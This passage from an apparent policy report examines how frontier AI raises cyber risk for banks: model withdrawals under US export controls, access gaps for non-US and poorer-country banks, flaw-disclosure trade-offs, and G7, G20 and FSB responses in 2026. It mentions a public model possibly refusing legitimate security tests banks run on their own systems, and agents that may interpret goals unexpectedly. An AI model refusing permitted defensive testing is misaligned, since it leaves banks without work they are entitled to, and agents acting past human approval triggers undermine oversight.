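That access ended for Anthropic's latest models when they were suspended under American export controls. The controls limited the models to US nationals, but the ESRB reports that Anthropic had to cut off all customers to comply, so American banks presumably lost access too. A bank outside the United States therefore cannot assume that it will keep access to an American model when it builds its defences.

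A delay in access to a frontier model can use up much of a defender's head start. If open-weight models lag the frontier by four to eight months, as AISI's evidence suggests, a bank with immediate access has that long to fix its software before anyone can download a similar model. A bank that gets access three months later has only one to five months.

Banks without access still gain when others find flaws in common software, because the maker sends the fix to every customer. They lose most on software that few American firms use, such as a bank's own programs or a European payment system. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that closed software made for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source software. This gives these systems some protection for now, but the IMF expects that protection to erode quickly.

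Supervisors have also had trouble getting information. In May 2026 Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB's members, who include Chinese authorities, on what Mythos could do, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. A briefing would help them write scenarios, but they would still have to rely on the company's own account for most of the information.

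It is unclear whether Anthropic has restored European banks' access to the models it withdrew, and there seems to have been no public statement on this since the ESRB's July report. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but a public model that refuses to attack software may also refuse some of the tests a bank wants to run on its own systems. In November the ECB said that large technology suppliers often have privileged access to the best models, so the gap in access has probably not closed.

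The ESRB suggests that the EU's AI Act could help with some of these concerns, because it applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. The act can set conditions for selling a model in the EU, but it probably couldn't make an American company supply a model that American law forbids it to export.

### Why poorer countries may be more exposed

The IMF says emerging and developing economies may be disproportionately exposed, because they often have fewer resources and attackers may look for weaker defences. A security team that costs $2 million a year would take 10% of the income of a bank that earns $20 million, but only 0.2% for a bank that earns $1 billion.

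Cheap attacks also make small banks worth targeting. Criminals who had to pay a skilled team $200,000 would have ignored a bank where they could steal only $100,000. If an AI model can attempt the attack for $400, they can try 100 such banks for $40,000 and profit from a single success. This reasoning supports the IMF's view, but it doesn't measure how much more often banks in poorer countries are attacked.

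Adrian and colleagues add that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk adequately. Suppose an outage would cost a bank $10 million, other firms in its country $20 million and firms abroad $30 million. The bank would pay up to $10 million to prevent it, and its government might pay up to $30 million. Only someone who also counted the foreign losses would pay up to $60 million. Richer countries may therefore gain from paying for some of poorer countries' defences, as well as from the training and information sharing that the IMF recommends.

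*The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 paper by Landis, an economist at the Central Bank of Barbados, maps how AI could affect a small, open economy through financial institutions, their customers, the supervisory authorities and the external economy. Shocks from abroad could reach Barbados through tourism, trade, capital flows and investor sentiment as well as through financial markets. The FPC's method in Britain starts with firms and markets, so it could easily miss shocks that arrive through tourism.

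The map should include tourism because a fall in AI shares could reduce spending on holidays. Suppose a hotel earns $10 million a year, has fixed costs of $7 million and must pay its bank $2 million. If American investors feel poorer and take fewer holidays, and the hotel's income falls by 15%, it has only $1.5 million left to pay the bank. Landis thinks many hotel jobs are fairly safe from replacement by AI in the near to medium term, but the hotels' lenders could still lose money if AI shares fall.

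Landis also describes how local banks could lose a service if a foreign regulator forced a supplier to withdraw a widely used product at short notice, much as Anthropic withdrew its models. Small lenders such as credit unions have little influence over a large foreign supplier, so they may not be able to negotiate more time. In a small country, a false rumour about one institution could also spread quickly and set off withdrawals at others.

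His paper reviews other people's research and does not estimate any of these effects. He calls AI an emerging issue for Barbados, not yet a clearly measurable systemic risk. He suggests that supervisors start with an inventory of how firms use AI and then map the suppliers they share. That order makes sense for a small authority, because it can compile an inventory just by questioning local firms, but could test a foreign cloud company only with that company's cooperation.

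### Whether to share software flaws

Sharing information about a flaw can speed up repairs, but it can also help attackers if it leaks. Suppose the American authorities learn which flaw the intruder used against the cloud company. If they tell 50 other authorities, banks around the world can protect themselves within hours. But if each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, compared with about 5% for five recipients.

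A leak is most dangerous before a fix exists, because it gives attackers a method that banks cannot yet block. Once the maker releases a fix, attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from it, so secrecy then protects very little. It would be reasonable to tell only a few authorities at first and everyone as soon as a fix is ready. Banks in the excluded countries would be exposed for longer, and those countries might include the ones with the weakest defences.

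Intelligence agencies have another reason to stay quiet. If an agency learned about an attack by reading the hackers' messages, the hackers could infer from a precise warning that someone was reading them. Governments may also want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it for their own spying, and the American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws.

The ESRB's scenario of a state attack, in which intelligence agencies expect the wrong targets, shows how secrecy can do harm. Some payment and settlement operators notice intrusion attempts, but the EU has no coordinated way to share the signs of an attack that uses a frontier model. If the operators had compared what they saw, they might have corrected the agencies' mistake without access to secret sources.

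Authorities could also send instructions without explaining them, such as telling banks to disconnect a certain program by noon. This protects the source, but a bank would have to stop a service without knowing why. A bank is more likely to obey if it has practised doing so, so such instructions would be a useful addition to the G7's exercises.

### What governments have agreed since May 2026

The G7 leaders said on 17 June that the risks of frontier AI call for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information and coordinate, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). They tasked finance ministers and central bank governors with examining AI's opportunities and risks in finance, backing work the ministers had begun in May.

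The G20 has mostly received advice. Its finance ministers and central bank governors were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, when the FSB published Bailey's August letter, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. The FSB sent them another letter before their meeting on 15 October. The reports that came with it included the final version of the FSB's practices for responsible AI adoption, according to Basar (2026) in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

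The FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents after the June draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must get human approval, and drops a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". The suggestion was dropped because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A global bank could use the practices as one standard for its agents in every country whose supervisors adopt them.

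Another of the October reports found gaps in countries' arrangements for temporary public funding to support banks in resolution, the process authorities use to deal with a failing bank. Those gaps could matter if a cyber attack turns late payments into losses. If the German bank in the example lost its records and failed, the authorities would need to know quickly who would fund its branches abroad.

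At its November meeting, the FSB made AI one of its priorities for 2027. It is also reviewing its crisis preparations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), and members agreed to link those preparations more closely to the vulnerabilities they have identified. That could lead to exercises that use real figures for foreign-currency borrowing or shared suppliers. The FSB plans to publish its full work programme in early 2027.

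Milliken and Seers report that on 26 November Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing AI models before and after their release. He argued that countries share these risks whatever their views on multilateralism, according to Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale*. China's cooperation matters because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, as the ESRB notes. But the raw results of a cyber test can include working attacks, so each side would have reason to withhold some results. Countries could agree on common tests and exchange only the scores, but they would then have to trust one another to run the tests honestly.

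The news site Lebanon24 reports that Britain plans to press for common global AI standards when it takes over the G20 presidency, and that Bailey wants authorities to have access to the leading companies' models. It also reports that President Trump has rejected any global oversight of the big American AI companies. Without American support, foreign authorities would depend on the companies to grant access voluntarily, and export controls could still end that access.
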